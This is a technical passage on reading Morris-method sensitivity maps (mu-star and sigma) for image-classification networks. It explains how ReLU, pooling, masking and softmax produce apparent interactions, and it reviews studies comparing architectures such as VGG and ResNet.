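A convolution multiplies the pixels under a filter by fixed weights and adds up the products. If the filter lies across the border between two regions, its output is the sum of a separate contribution from each, so the convolution alone creates no interaction between them.

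The interaction arises in the next step, when the unit subtracts a threshold from the sum and a function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero. In the table, the left region contributes 2 when visible, and a hidden region contributes nothing.

| Right region's contribution | Threshold | Output with both hidden | Only left visible | Only right visible | Both visible | Left region's effects | Sigma |
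|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0 and two positive contributions, ReLU changes nothing, so the regions' effects remain additive. With a threshold of 3, the unit responds only if both regions are visible. When the right region contributes −2, showing it suppresses the response to the left one.

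Regions that lie far apart can interact only in deeper layers. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer touches more than one 32 by 32 square at only about 12 percent of its positions, but the area of the image that can influence a unit grows with depth. For example, a network might apply two layers of 3 by 3 filters, halve the grid by pooling, apply two more layers, halve the grid again and apply another three. This area is then 5 pixels wide after the second layer of filters, 14 after the fourth and 40 after the seventh. From the seventh layer on, every unit away from the image's edge combines pixels from at least two squares. In a trained network, few visible parts of an object are therefore likely to have a sigma of exactly zero, so the size of sigma is more useful to know than whether it is zero.

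Pooling combines neighbouring responses into one. Average pooling is a sum with fixed weights, so it creates no interactions. Max pooling keeps only the largest response. If region 1 produces a response of 5 and region 2 a response of 4 in the same pooling window, region 1 adds 5 when region 2 is hidden and 1 when it is visible. Region 2 adds 4 when region 1 is hidden and nothing when it is visible. Both have a sigma of 2, but hiding only region 2 in the intact image would show no effect. The small digit classifier in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* uses convolution, ReLU and max pooling, so its pixels can interact through either ReLU or max pooling.

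Saturation means the response levels off once there is enough evidence. ReLU has no upper limit, but a later layer can create one by subtracting one unit's output from another's. For an input *s*, the difference max(0, *s*) − max(0, *s* − 2) rises until *s* reaches 2 and then stays at 2. If each of two regions contributes 2 to *s*, either one brings the difference to 2 and the other adds nothing. Softmax also levels off, so probabilities can have a high sigma even where the logits are additive.

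In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, made confident predictions with 95 percent of the image masked. This fits with saturation, because once a few pixels have made a probability high, the rest of the image can add little to it. However, they searched for the pixels to keep, so the result does not show how often random masks would reveal this redundancy. The values that replaced the masked pixels may also have contributed to the predictions.

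Some networks multiply activations as well as adding them. EfficientNet, for example, averages each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image and uses the averages to scale the channels. A region in one corner can therefore strengthen or weaken the response to a region in the opposite corner, even if no single filter covers both.

Interactions inside the network don't always reach the score. One unit may compute max(0, *s*) and another max(0, −*s*), and both create interactions if *s* combines two regions. If the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, the result is *s*, which is additive. A low sigma for a logit therefore describes the network's output and not its individual units.

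The mask itself can also make two neighbouring squares interact. Suppose both squares show plain sky and the filler is black. A sharp edge appears between them when exactly one is hidden, but not when both are hidden or both are visible. An edge-detecting filter then responds as in the exclusive-or score, so both squares may have a mu near zero and a clearly higher mu-star and sigma. This is a form of missingness bias, and another filler or the layer masking of Balasubramanian and Feizi may reduce it.

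### Curvature in a single region

With graded masks, a region can have a high sigma without interacting with anything. Suppose that the score is *z*², where *z* is the strength at which one region is visible, with four levels and a step of 2/3:

- from 0 to 2/3, the effect is (4/9 − 0) / (2/3) = 2/3
- from 1/3 to 1, the effect is (1 − 1/9) / (2/3) = 4/3.

If both moves are equally frequent, mu-star is 1 and sigma is 1/3, even though the score depends on no other region. This grid is widely used. For example, *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) uses four levels and a step of two-thirds for seven inputs to a human physiology simulator.

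The simplest check is to repeat the measurement with a step of 1, so that the region is either fully hidden or fully visible. The next table gives the first region's sigma at three step sizes, for *z*² and for the product *z*₁*z*₂, which is a pure interaction. The second region is equally likely to be at each of the four levels.

| Step | Sigma for *z*² | Sigma for *z*₁*z*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
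| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 |

Only the full step removes curvature from sigma while leaving the interaction. Smaller steps make the two harder to tell apart because they pick up more of the curve's changing slope. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) applies Morris's method with a step of 1/100 to a model with four inputs. The one input that appears only in a linear term has a sigma of 0, and its measures stay the same whatever the step. The other three have sigmas between 0.28 and 0.58, and their measures vary with the step unless it is small. Changing the step can therefore show that an input is not linear.

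An analyst who already has results from graded masks can group each region's effects by starting strength instead of running the network again. In the *z*² example, all the effects measured between mask strengths 0 and 2/3 are equal, and so are all those measured between 1/3 and 1. The entire spread lies between the two groups, as expected from curvature without interaction. Any spread within a group must come from interactions with other regions.

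UQpy's *Function with nonlinearities / parameter dependencies* is a convenient test for code that does this. The function is 0.01*X*₁ + *X*₂ + 0.4*X*₃² + *X*₄*X*₅, so *X*₃ has curvature but no interaction, and *X*₄ and *X*₅ interact with each other. On the four-level grid, sigma should be about 0.13 for *X*₃ and about 0.37 for each of *X*₄ and *X*₅. With on/off values, sigma falls to 0 for *X*₃ and rises to 0.5 for each of *X*₄ and *X*₅.

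The two causes can occur together, as they do in a model of metal deformation that *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* analyses with several methods. After 44 runs of Morris's method, input 6, one of ten, had both a large mean effect and a large sigma. The review concludes that this input takes part in an interaction, which sigma alone could not establish. Its other analyses confirm the interaction but also find curvature. In an approximation of the model built from 1,000 runs, the interaction of inputs 3 and 6 accounted for 6 percent of the output's variance, and that of inputs 6 and 7 for 3 percent. The output also fell along a curve as input 6 rose. A separate screening design with 25 runs found a squared term for input 6 with about the same coefficient as its interaction with input 7.

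### Differences between images

Pooling effects from several photographs can also raise sigma. Suppose a region's effect is always 0 in one photograph and always 2 in another. The region is additive in both, but its pooled effects have a mean of 1 and a sigma of 1.

If each image has the same number of effects, the pooled variance splits exactly into two parts:

pooled sigma² = average of the images' own sigma² + variance of the images' mus.

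For example, a region might have effects of 1, 1, 3 and 3 in image A and 4, 4, 8 and 8 in image B.

| | Mu | Sigma² |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 1 |
| Image B | 6 | 4 |
| Pooled | 4 | 6.5 |

The average within-image variance is 2.5 and the variance of the two mus is 4, so the pooled variance is 6.5 and the pooled sigma is about 2.55. Interactions within the images alone would give a sigma of √2.5, or about 1.58.

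With few trajectories per image, sampling error inflates the between-image part of the variance, because each estimated mu differs from the true one. The average excess is the within-image variance divided by *r*, the number of trajectories per image. With a within-image variance of 2.5 and five trajectories, the variance of the estimated mus would be about 0.5 even if every image had the same true mu. The analyst can subtract this excess, using within-image variances with *r* − 1 in the denominator.

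The between-image part can be large for two reasons. The cell may contain a muzzle in one photograph and grass in another, or it may contain a muzzle in both but affect the output more in the photograph where the ears are out of frame. The cell's effect depends on the rest of the picture only in the second case. Pasting the same muzzle into several photographs keeps the cell's content constant, so any remaining difference in its average effect must come from the surroundings. The seams of the pasted patch may also affect the output, so the result is better evidence if the patch fits its surroundings.

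### Random replacements

If the replacement for a removed region changes between runs, it adds its own spread to sigma. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) replaces a patch with the same part of other photographs and averages the network's prediction over ten such samples. Using more samples made no significant difference in its experiments. However, those experiments estimated an average prediction, and ten samples may be too few to estimate sigma.

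If an additive region contributes 3 points and its replacements' contributions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, using one fresh replacement per effect gives the region a sigma of 1 instead of 0. Averaging each effect over ten replacements reduces sigma to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The analyst can measure this extra spread directly by keeping one context fixed and remeasuring the effect with new replacements for the region. The variance of those repeats is the replacement's share of sigma², and subtracting it leaves the part due to the context. The replacement's share may differ between contexts, so it is better to measure it in several and average the variances.

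Drawing new replacements for all the hidden regions before every run inflates sigma much more. In a typical context with 49 regions, 24 of the others are hidden. If each adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each run, the difference between the runs has a variance of 24 + 24, plus 1 for the region under study. Sigma is then 7 even for a region that interacts with nothing. The other hidden regions should therefore keep the same replacements in both runs. Drawing one replacement per region at the start and using it throughout is even simpler. Sigma then comes only from the network, but it is specific to those replacements, so a second set is a useful check.

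### Correlation in the photographs and interaction in the network

Regions can appear together in photographs without interacting in the network. Suppose a network adds 3 points for each visible eye, and that of 100 portraits, 45 show both eyes, 45 show neither, 5 show only the left and 5 show only the right. The average score is 5.7 for the portraits that show the left eye and 0.3 for those that do not. The difference of 5.4 is nearly twice what the left eye contributes, because the right eye is usually visible at the same time. Random masks on a portrait that shows both eyes remove this correlation. The left eye then adds 3 points in every context and has a sigma of 0. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* similarly contrasts Morris's method, which intervenes on the inputs, with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, when SHAP is applied to observed data.

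The reverse also happens. For example, every photograph in a collection might contain one ball, on either the left or the right, and a network might keep the larger of its responses to the two sides. Pasting a second ball into a photograph would add little or nothing to the score, so the network treats the two balls as redundant even though they never occur together in the collection. A sigma map of an original photograph would not reveal this redundancy, because there is only one ball to hide.

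Even when the masks are random, the replacement method can reintroduce correlation between regions. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* also tests replacements that depend on the surrounding pixels, because substituting unrelated patches gave too much importance to pixels that their neighbours predict well. Such replacements are reasonable for a map of importance, but they make sigma harder to interpret. Suppose the network adds 2 points for each eye and the replacement method can reconstruct either eye from the other. If at least one eye is visible, the method restores any hidden one and the score is 4. If both are hidden, the score is 0. Each eye now has an effect of 4 when the other is hidden and 0 when it is visible, which gives a sigma of 2. The network is additive, and the apparent redundancy comes from the similarity between eyes in the data. With a fixed filler, sigma would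 return to 0, provided the filler does not itself cause an interaction.

A sigma from independent masks is a property of the network's function, but it may depend on combinations of hidden regions that never occur in use. If no camera records a face with one eye greyed out, an interaction between the eyes may have no practical consequence. Hiding both eyes as a single region is then closer to real use, for example when someone wears sunglasses.

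### Rules of thumb for sigma divided by mu-star

Some analysts interpret the ratio of sigma to mu-star with fixed thresholds. Garcia Sanchez, Lacarrière and colleagues (2012), in *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations*, screened 24 inputs of a heating model for a seven-storey apartment building. They call an input almost linear if the ratio is below 0.1, monotonic (raising it always moves the output in the same direction) between 0.1 and 0.5, and almost monotonic between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, they expect marked non-monotonic behaviour or interactions. The plotting code of SALib (2015) draws lines at the same three ratios.

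The thresholds come from the normal distribution, in which about 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If sigma is a tenth of mu, most effects are within 20 percent of mu, so they are almost constant. If sigma is half of mu, 1.96 sigma is slightly less than mu, so nearly all effects have the same sign. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues recognised that real effects may be far from normally distributed, and checked the rule against their results. When sigma was smaller than the absolute value of mu, mu-star nearly equalled the absolute value of mu for most inputs, so the effects seldom changed sign. When sigma was larger than the absolute value of mu, the ratio of sigma to mu-star was between 1 and 2, and they considered non-monotonic behaviour clearly established.

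This rule can easily fail for image regions. Suppose the network gives one point only if four regions are all visible, like the quarters of the car wheel. Mu-star is then 0.125, sigma is about 0.33 and the ratio is about 2.6. Yet showing a region never lowers the score, so the network is monotonic in all four. The table applies the thresholds to this case and four others.

| Effects of the region | Mu-star | Sigma | Ratio | Reading by the thresholds | Does the sign change? |
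|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every context | 1 | 0 | 0 | almost linear | no |
| 1 in 31 of 32 contexts, −1 in the other | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | monotonic | yes |
| 1 in half of the contexts, 0 in the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | borderline | no |
| 1 in half of the contexts, −1 in the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | borderline | yes |
| 1 in one context out of eight, 0 in the rest | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.6 | non-monotonic or interacting | no |

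The thresholds correctly flag the four-way AND as interacting, but a high ratio of sigma to mu-star is not evidence that an effect changes sign. Sign changes alone cannot raise the ratio above 1. The formula for sigma² at the start shows that sigma exceeds mu-star only if the variance of the absolute effects is larger than mu², which requires effects of different sizes.

Exceptions also occur outside image analysis. mogp-emulator's *Example* includes an input with a mu and a mu-star of 0.27 and a sigma of 0.36, a sigma to mu-star ratio of about 1.3, although the documentation describes the function as monotonic. In the heating model, insulation thickness had a ratio above 1. Thicker insulation is unlikely to increase the need for heating, so a more likely reason is that the first few centimetres save much more energy than the last few. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues suggest that the non-linear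 influence of thickness may explain the spread.

Comparing mu-star with the absolute value of mu is a better test of whether a region's effect changes direction, because the two differ whenever the sample contains effects of both signs. The comparison can still miss a rare reversal. If the sign changes in one context out of 32, there is a 53 percent chance that 20 trajectories all miss that context.

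When on/off masks show each region half of the time, interactions account for sigma²/(mu² + sigma²) of a region's total variance. If the region's effects never change sign, this share is about 1 percent at a sigma/mu-star ratio of 0.1, 20 percent at 0.5 and 50 percent at 1. It is 87.5 percent for the four-way AND. If the effects do change sign, mu is smaller than mu-star and the share is higher than the ratio suggests, so it is safer to calculate the share directly from mu and sigma.

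The number of trajectories, *r*, also limits the ratio of sigma to mu-star. If only one of a region's *r* effects is non-zero, the ratio reaches its maximum of √(*r* − 1) when sigma is calculated by dividing by *r*, whatever the size of that effect. This maximum is 3 with 10 trajectories and about 4.4 with 20. A ratio this high comes from a single context, so interpreting it requires more trajectories. Ratios are also unreliable when mu-star is close to zero. A background patch with a mu-star of 0.01 and a sigma of 0.03 has a ratio of 3, but it may not matter to a logit that varies by 10 points.

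The same input can have different ratios in different experiments. When Garcia Sanchez and colleagues narrowed the ranges of most inputs to a tenth, almost all of them fell into the linear zone. Reducing the number of varied inputs from 24 to 12 lowered most of the sigmas slightly, because fewer inputs could interact. Taking the logarithm of the heating load brought the ratios of several temperature inputs close to 0.1, because their effects partly multiply. But it moved the heat given off by the occupants out of the linear zone, because that heat adds to the load instead of multiplying it. A fixed threshold doesn't account for these choices, so reports of the ratio should also give the score, the masks and the number of regions.

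### A checklist for a pair of maps

An analyst with a map of mu-star and a map of sigma for the same photograph can go through these checks in order.

1. Run the same mask twice. If the scores differ by more than a rounding error, look for dropout or a replacement that changes between runs, and fix it before reading sigma.
2. Make sure that all the effects come from one image. If they come from several, split the variance and use the within-image part.
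3. Check that the masks are on/off. If they are graded, repeat the measurement with a step of 1 for the regions with a high sigma.
4. If the score is a probability, recompute both maps from the saved logits. If the logits show little sigma, the interaction comes mainly from softmax.
5. Compare the object with plain background. If both have similar values, repeat the measurement with another filler, and use a fixed one if the original depended on neighbouring pixels.
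6. Draw both maps in points of score and with the same colour scale. With a scale of its own, even a tiny sigma can look dramatic.
7. Hide all the regions that are low on both maps at once. Call them negligible only if the score barely changes.
8. Where mu-star is high and sigma is low, calculate the interaction share from mu and sigma. If it is only a few percent, treat the region as nearly additive for this image, this replacement and these masks.
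9. Where sigma is high, list the individual effects. Count how many are clearly different from zero and how many are negative, and add trajectories if the result depends on one or two of them.
10. Describe what remains as an effect that depends on other regions. The two maps don't identify those regions, and they can't show whether the regions are redundant or needed together.

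## What studies of networks have found

Researchers have used mu-star, sigma and related measures to draw conclusions about whole networks, for example that newer architectures rely more on interactions than older ones. Such conclusions are harder to justify than a map of one photograph. Even if two networks combine regions in the same way, their sigma can differ because of the scale of their outputs, their training or their response to masks.

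### Ranking pixels on handwritten digits

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, applied Morris's method to single pixels. They trained a two-layer convolutional network to 99 percent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They ranked the 784 pixels by several sensitivity measures, using 50 samples at four levels for Morris's method. They graded each ranking by how accurately the digits could be classified from the top-ranked pixels alone, starting with 84 pixels and adding 100 at a time.

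With 684 pixels, all the rankings gave nearly the same accuracy. They differed most with 84 pixels, about 11 percent of the image, where Morris's method had the highest accuracy. Accuracy was below 80 percent with the 84 most important pixels and below 60 percent with the 84 least important. Mu-star, sigma and the total Sobol index did best overall, with high accuracy from their top-ranked pixels and much lower accuracy from their bottom-ranked ones.

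This is good evidence that both mu-star and sigma can find the pixels that matter in a small network. It's less clear that Morris's method is more efficient than the others. Sadeghi and Matwin list 50 samples for Morris and 1,000 for Delta, which measures how much the output's distribution shifts when one input is fixed. If the 50 samples are trajectories, they take 50 × 785 = 39,250 forward passes, whereas 1,000 samples for Delta can take just 1,000. They also chose the settings and sample sizes by grid search, so the comparison partly reflects how well each method was tuned.

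The digits are centred, so ranking regions by their distance from the middle of the image might also do well. Comparing mu-star with that ranking would show how much mu-star adds.

The good result for sigma is weak evidence about interactions. Suppose one pixel has effects of 1 and 3 in two contexts, and another has effects of 2 and 6. The first has a mu-star of 2 and a sigma of 1, and the second has a mu-star of 4 and a sigma of 2. Both measures double because the effects double. If pixels differ mainly in the size of their effects, mu-star and sigma will rank them in the same order whether interactions are strong or weak.

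The effects of the important pixels must vary, because sigma could not have ranked the pixels if every effect were constant. But with four levels, some of that variation may come from curvature rather than interactions, and using two levels would remove that contribution. The effects may also have been measured on unusual images. If every pixel can take any level from black to white, as in SALib's standard design, the starting images are random noise rather than digits.

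### The claim about VGG and ResNet

*Beyond Pixels* applies Morris's method to groups of pixels instead of single pixels, an approach called Morris screening with input partitioning (MoSIP). The paper tests it on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and on Biased-MNIST, in which irrelevant cues such as colour correlate with the digits. According to its abstract, newer networks such as ResNet make more use of non-linearities and interactions than VGG does, but do not extract fundamentally more relevant features.

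VGG is an older design that passes the image through a plain stack of convolutional layers. ResNet groups its layers into residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. The shortcut that carries the input around the block's layers makes very deep networks easier to train.

The first part of the claim would mean that the two networks have similar mu-star maps, and the second that ResNet has higher sigmas. The phrase "non-linearities and interactions" fits sigma, which covers both unless the masks are on/off. InterpretML's documentation describes sigma's inability to separate the two as a trade-off for the method's speed.

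Similar mu-star maps would not prove that two networks use the same features, because mu-star measures how much a region matters, not what the network detects there. Both networks may depend on the region around a dog's eye, for example, one because of its colour and the other because of its outline.

Some evidence also suggests that different architectures use different parts of an image. *I Am Big, You Are Little* (2025) compares the smallest sets of pixels that networks need to classify an image. These sets differed in size and position between architectures, and those of EVA and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, stood out most. For one photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152 needed very few pixels, and they came from a completely different region than those the other networks needed.

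Networks with different smallest sufficient sets could still have similar mu-star maps. Suppose two networks can each recognise a face from either eye alone, and both eyes have the same mu-star in both networks. A search for the smallest sufficient set might still return the left eye for one network and the right eye for the other.

### What a fair comparison of sigma requires

Comparing the two networks requires a common score scale. If one network's logits are twice as large as the other's in every context, all its mu-stars and sigmas are also twice as large, even though both networks combine the regions in the same way. Dividing sigma by mu-star or comparing the interaction share, sigma²/(mu² + sigma²), removes this difference.

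Neither remedy helps if the score flattens out, as a probability does. In the earlier example of two additive regions, here called network B, each region added 4 to a logit of −2. In a hypothetical network A, each region adds only 2.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits with none, one and both visible | −2, 0, 2 | −2, 2, 6 |
| Probabilities with none, one and both visible | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0.119, 0.881, 0.998 |
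| Mu-star in logits | 2 | 4 |
| Sigma in logits | 0 | 0 |
| Mu-star in probabilities | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Sigma in probabilities | 0 | 0.32 |
| Interaction share in probabilities | 0 | 35 percent |

A and B both add up the evidence and differ only in that B is more confident, but an analyst who compared probabilities would conclude that B uses interactions and A does not. A newer network could likewise appear to rely more on interactions than VGG does because it is more confident.

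Using logits, or the difference between two logits, avoids this problem. Choosing photographs that both networks classify correctly and with similar confidence also helps. *I Am Big, You Are Little* found that misclassified images needed larger sets of pixels, so including one network's mistakes could distort the comparison.

Sigma should be calculated within each image before averaging, because a pooled sigma also includes differences between photographs. Both networks should receive the same masks with the same regions, which allows a paired comparison for each photograph. Comparing the VGG and ResNet architectures requires several copies of each, trained from different random weights, to see whether the difference between architectures is larger than the difference between copies.

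The response to masking is harder to equalise between networks. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches performed far better on images masked with grey squares than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. If the ResNet in a comparison was trained with a more modern recipe than the VGG, a difference in sigma may come from the training rather than the architecture. Repeating the comparison with a different replacement for the masked regions would help, but training both architectures with the same recipe would be better.

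Even a fair comparison of sigmas could miss an important difference in how networks use the parts of an image. In *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) applied explanation methods to whole datasets. They found that transformers and ConvNeXt were more "compositional", meaning that they considered several parts jointly. Traditional convolutional networks were less compositional and more "disjunctive", meaning roughly that any of several alternative sets of parts could support a decision.

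These two kinds of behaviour resemble AND and OR, which have identical mu, mu-star and sigma under uniform masks. A compositional network and a disjunctive one could therefore have the same sigma maps. This comparison doesn't directly test the claim in *Beyond Pixels*, because VGG and the original ResNets would both count as traditional networks. But it suggests that the kind of interaction may distinguish architectures better than the amount of interaction.

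### Mean dimension: how many inputs act together

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, compared architectures by their mean dimension, a single number for each network. It is the sum of the total Sobol indices, or the average number of inputs in a term of the output's expansion. For the two eyes of the invented face network, the mean dimension is 1.26. It would be 1 without interactions.

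Their estimator changes one input at a time, much like an elementary effect, but takes the new value from another image in the dataset:

mean dimension = (sum over all inputs of the mean squared change in the output) / (2 × variance of the output).

The formula requires independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Hahn and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis (PCA) to describe each image as a mixture of patterns whose amounts are uncorrelated across the dataset. They put a layer in front of the trained network that converts these amounts back into pixels, so the network can take the amounts as input without retraining, and its outputs stay the same. The estimator replaces one amount at a time.

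They first tested the estimator on a small network trained to reproduce the Ishigami function, a standard test function with three independent inputs. The function's exact mean dimension is 1.24, and 20 estimates averaged 1.241. They then trained several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and used the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class as the output.

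| Network | Mean dimension | Test error, percent |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 or 8.06 | 19.18 or 21.19 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20 |

The paper gives two sets of values for ResNet-101, one in the comparison with LeNet-5 and DenseNet-121 and one in the comparison of ResNets. The mean dimension differs by 0.15 between the two sets. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also differ by 0.15, so their order is uncertain.

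All the mean dimensions are far smaller than 3,072, the number of inputs. Hahn and colleagues report that Owen and Hoyt, who pioneered the use of mean dimension for neural networks, also found values far below the number of inputs. Most of the variance therefore seems to come from terms that involve only a few inputs.

LeNet-5, a small, early network, has the lowest mean dimension by a wide margin. This fits the idea that newer networks use interactions more, although VGG was not among the networks tested. Depth alone doesn't explain the differences, because DenseNet-121 has many more layers than ResNet-18 but a lower mean dimension. A higher mean dimension also doesn't guarantee better classification, since ResNet-152 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same test error but mean dimensions of 7.80 and 6.14.

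The mean dimension also rose during training before levelling off. LeNet-5 levelled off earlier than the deeper networks, so stopping training too early would understate the differences between them. Some interaction is present even without training, so an untrained copy of each architecture would be a useful baseline. A small network with random weights and 200 random inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

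### How much of the mean dimension comes from the score

Hahn and colleagues also treated each unit of LeNet-5 as an output and averaged the mean dimensions within each layer. With ReLU, these were the results:

| Stage | Average mean dimension |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 1.24 |
| Max pooling | 1.10 |
| Second convolution | 0.90 |
| ReLU | 1.73 |
| Max pooling | 3.22 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.79 |
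| ReLU | 2.34 |
| Last fully connected layer (logits) | 0.89 |
| Negative log-probability | 2.69 |

The first convolution creates no interactions, so its value is 1, as expected. Each ReLU raises the value, and the one after the first fully connected layer raises it the most, from 0.79 to 2.34. The second max pooling raises it almost as much, from 1.73 to 3.22.

The end of the table matters most for comparing networks. The measured interaction averages 0.89 for the logits and 2.69 for the negative log-probability, which suggests that much of it appears when the logits are converted to a score. In the version with tanh, it rises from 1.15 to 3.18 at the same point.

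Networks A and B show how this can happen. Their logits are additive, so both have a mean dimension of 1 on that scale. For the negative log-probability, the mean dimension is 1.09 for A and 1.28 for B, because B is more confident and its score flattens more. ResNet's higher value could partly reflect such a difference in confidence. Measuring all the networks in logits would show how much of the gap remains.

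The mean dimensions of 0.79 and 0.89 in the table also suggest a problem with the inputs. With independent inputs, a mean dimension can't be less than 1, because every term that varies contains at least one input. Sampling error alone probably can't explain values this low. A more likely cause is that PCA makes the inputs uncorrelated but not independent, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge.

For example, suppose the amounts of two patterns always have the same size, either 0 or 2 with equal probability, while their signs vary independently. The amounts are uncorrelated, but the size of one can be worked out from the other. If the output is the sum of the two sizes, the patterns do not interact and the mean dimension should be 1. The estimator gives 0.5, because the sizes vary together in the data but not when the estimator replaces one of them. If the output is the first size minus half the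 second, the estimator gives 5, although the patterns still do not interact. Patterns in real photographs are unlikely to be so perfectly dependent, but weaker dependence could still push the estimates in either direction.

Even with a perfect estimator, these would be interactions between patterns spread across the image and not between regions. The distinction matters because changing the inputs can create or remove an interaction. The product of two pixel values, *pq*, is a pure interaction when both pixels vary around zero. But it equals

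((*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²) / 4,

which is additive if the inputs are the sum and the difference of the two pixels. Conversely, *p*² depends on one pixel only, but it becomes an interaction when written in terms of the sum and the difference. A network's mean dimension on PCA patterns therefore can't predict the sigma of its regions.

When masks show each region half of the time, the total indices calculated from mu and sigma add up to the mean dimension for regions. Calculating this mean dimension in logits, one photograph at a time, would test the claim about VGG and ResNet more directly.

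Hahn and colleagues made maps of single pixels, using the same estimator without PCA. Pixels near the border mattered least for all three architectures. The unimportant border was wider for LeNet-5 than for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101, which they take as a possible sign that the deeper networks use more of the image. This is weak evidence against the idea that newer networks differ only in how they combine the same features. However, the maps average over many photographs, and a single pixel taken from one image looks out of place in another.

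### Does global analysis scale to large networks?

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, consider global sensitivity analysis practically impossible for large convolutional networks, but they calculated Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight medical measurements, using 65,536 sample points. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. A network retrained on these three and insulin had an average test accuracy of about 80 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for the original network. Retraining on the other four measurements gave about 69 percent.

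Researchers switched to a local method for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 because each image has 3,072 inputs instead of eight. With that many inputs, it is reasonable not to calculate Sobol indices for every colour value of every pixel. However, the number of forward passes depends on the number of inputs, not on the size of the network, so grouping pixels reduces it sharply.

Miao and Matveev already display many of their maps in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 64 such blocks. If each block were one input, 20 Morris trajectories would take 1,300 passes. Even first-order and total Sobol indices would be feasible. The usual sampling design needs *N*(*k* + 2) passes for *k* inputs, so 64 blocks with *N* = 1,024 would take 67,584 passes, about as many as there were sample points for the diabetes network.

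Varying something other than pixels can also keep the number of inputs small. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025), which Matveev also co-authored, calculates Sobol indices and Shapley values for image augmentations, which are changes to all or part of a picture. It uses them to find the units in a network that respond most to each change. Global analysis is therefore possible for convolutional networks if the analyst chooses a manageable set of inputs.

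The local method adds a small amount to one colour value in one pixel and records how the length of a block's output vector changes. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. In VGG-16, the changes shrank with depth to the order of 0.01 in the fifth and last block, while in the last group of layers in ResNet-18 they were still on the order of 1. Miao and Matveev conclude that ResNet-18's shortcut connections help preserve sensitivity in deep layers.

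The method changes one pixel slightly and leaves the rest of the photograph intact. With only one context per image, it has no equivalent of sigma and does not measure interactions, so this result does not support the claim that ResNet uses more of them.

The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare between networks. Multiplying all the activations in a block by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes the block look 100 times more sensitive. The length can also hide a change. If two activations go from 3 and 4 to 5 and 0, the length is 5 both times, so the measured sensitivity is zero. Measuring the change in a logit would avoid both problems.

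VGG-16 and ResNet-18 had similar test accuracy (84.9 and 83.0 percent), but ResNet-18 had higher training accuracy (98.4 percent against 92 percent). It may therefore have been more confident on the training images, which would matter for any comparison based on probabilities. Miao and Matveev write that their sensitivity maps don't support many firm conclusions, so they turn to another method.

### Interactions between the blocks of a residual network

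In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) study interactions inside residual networks by switching the corrections of whole blocks on and off. The shortcuts stay in place, so information can still pass through the network when a correction is off. ResNet-18 has eight blocks and therefore 256 on/off masks, and ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and 65,536 masks. These numbers are small enough that they could test every mask, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs for ResNet-18 and 1,000 for ResNet-34.

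These are interactions between parts of the network, and they can exist without any interaction between image regions. Suppose each of two blocks adds a correction equal to its input. The network returns *x* with both corrections off, 2*x* with one on, and 4*x* with both on. The blocks interact, because the second correction adds *x* when the first is off and 2*x* when it is on. But in each case the output is a fixed multiple of the input, so if *x* is the sum of contributions from several regions, each region has a constant effect and a sigma of 0.

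Conversely, a single block with a ReLU can make two regions interact, even though the block has no other block to interact with.

Yan and colleagues expressed the output as a sum of coefficients, one for each set of blocks. A set's coefficient is what its blocks jointly add, beyond what its smaller subsets explain, when all other corrections are off. They squared the coefficients and summed them separately for each set size. The total was largest for sets of five blocks in ResNet-18 and sets of ten in ResNet-34. They concluded that the networks depend mainly on medium-sized and large groups of blocks, and that the most important groups vary between photographs around a shared core.

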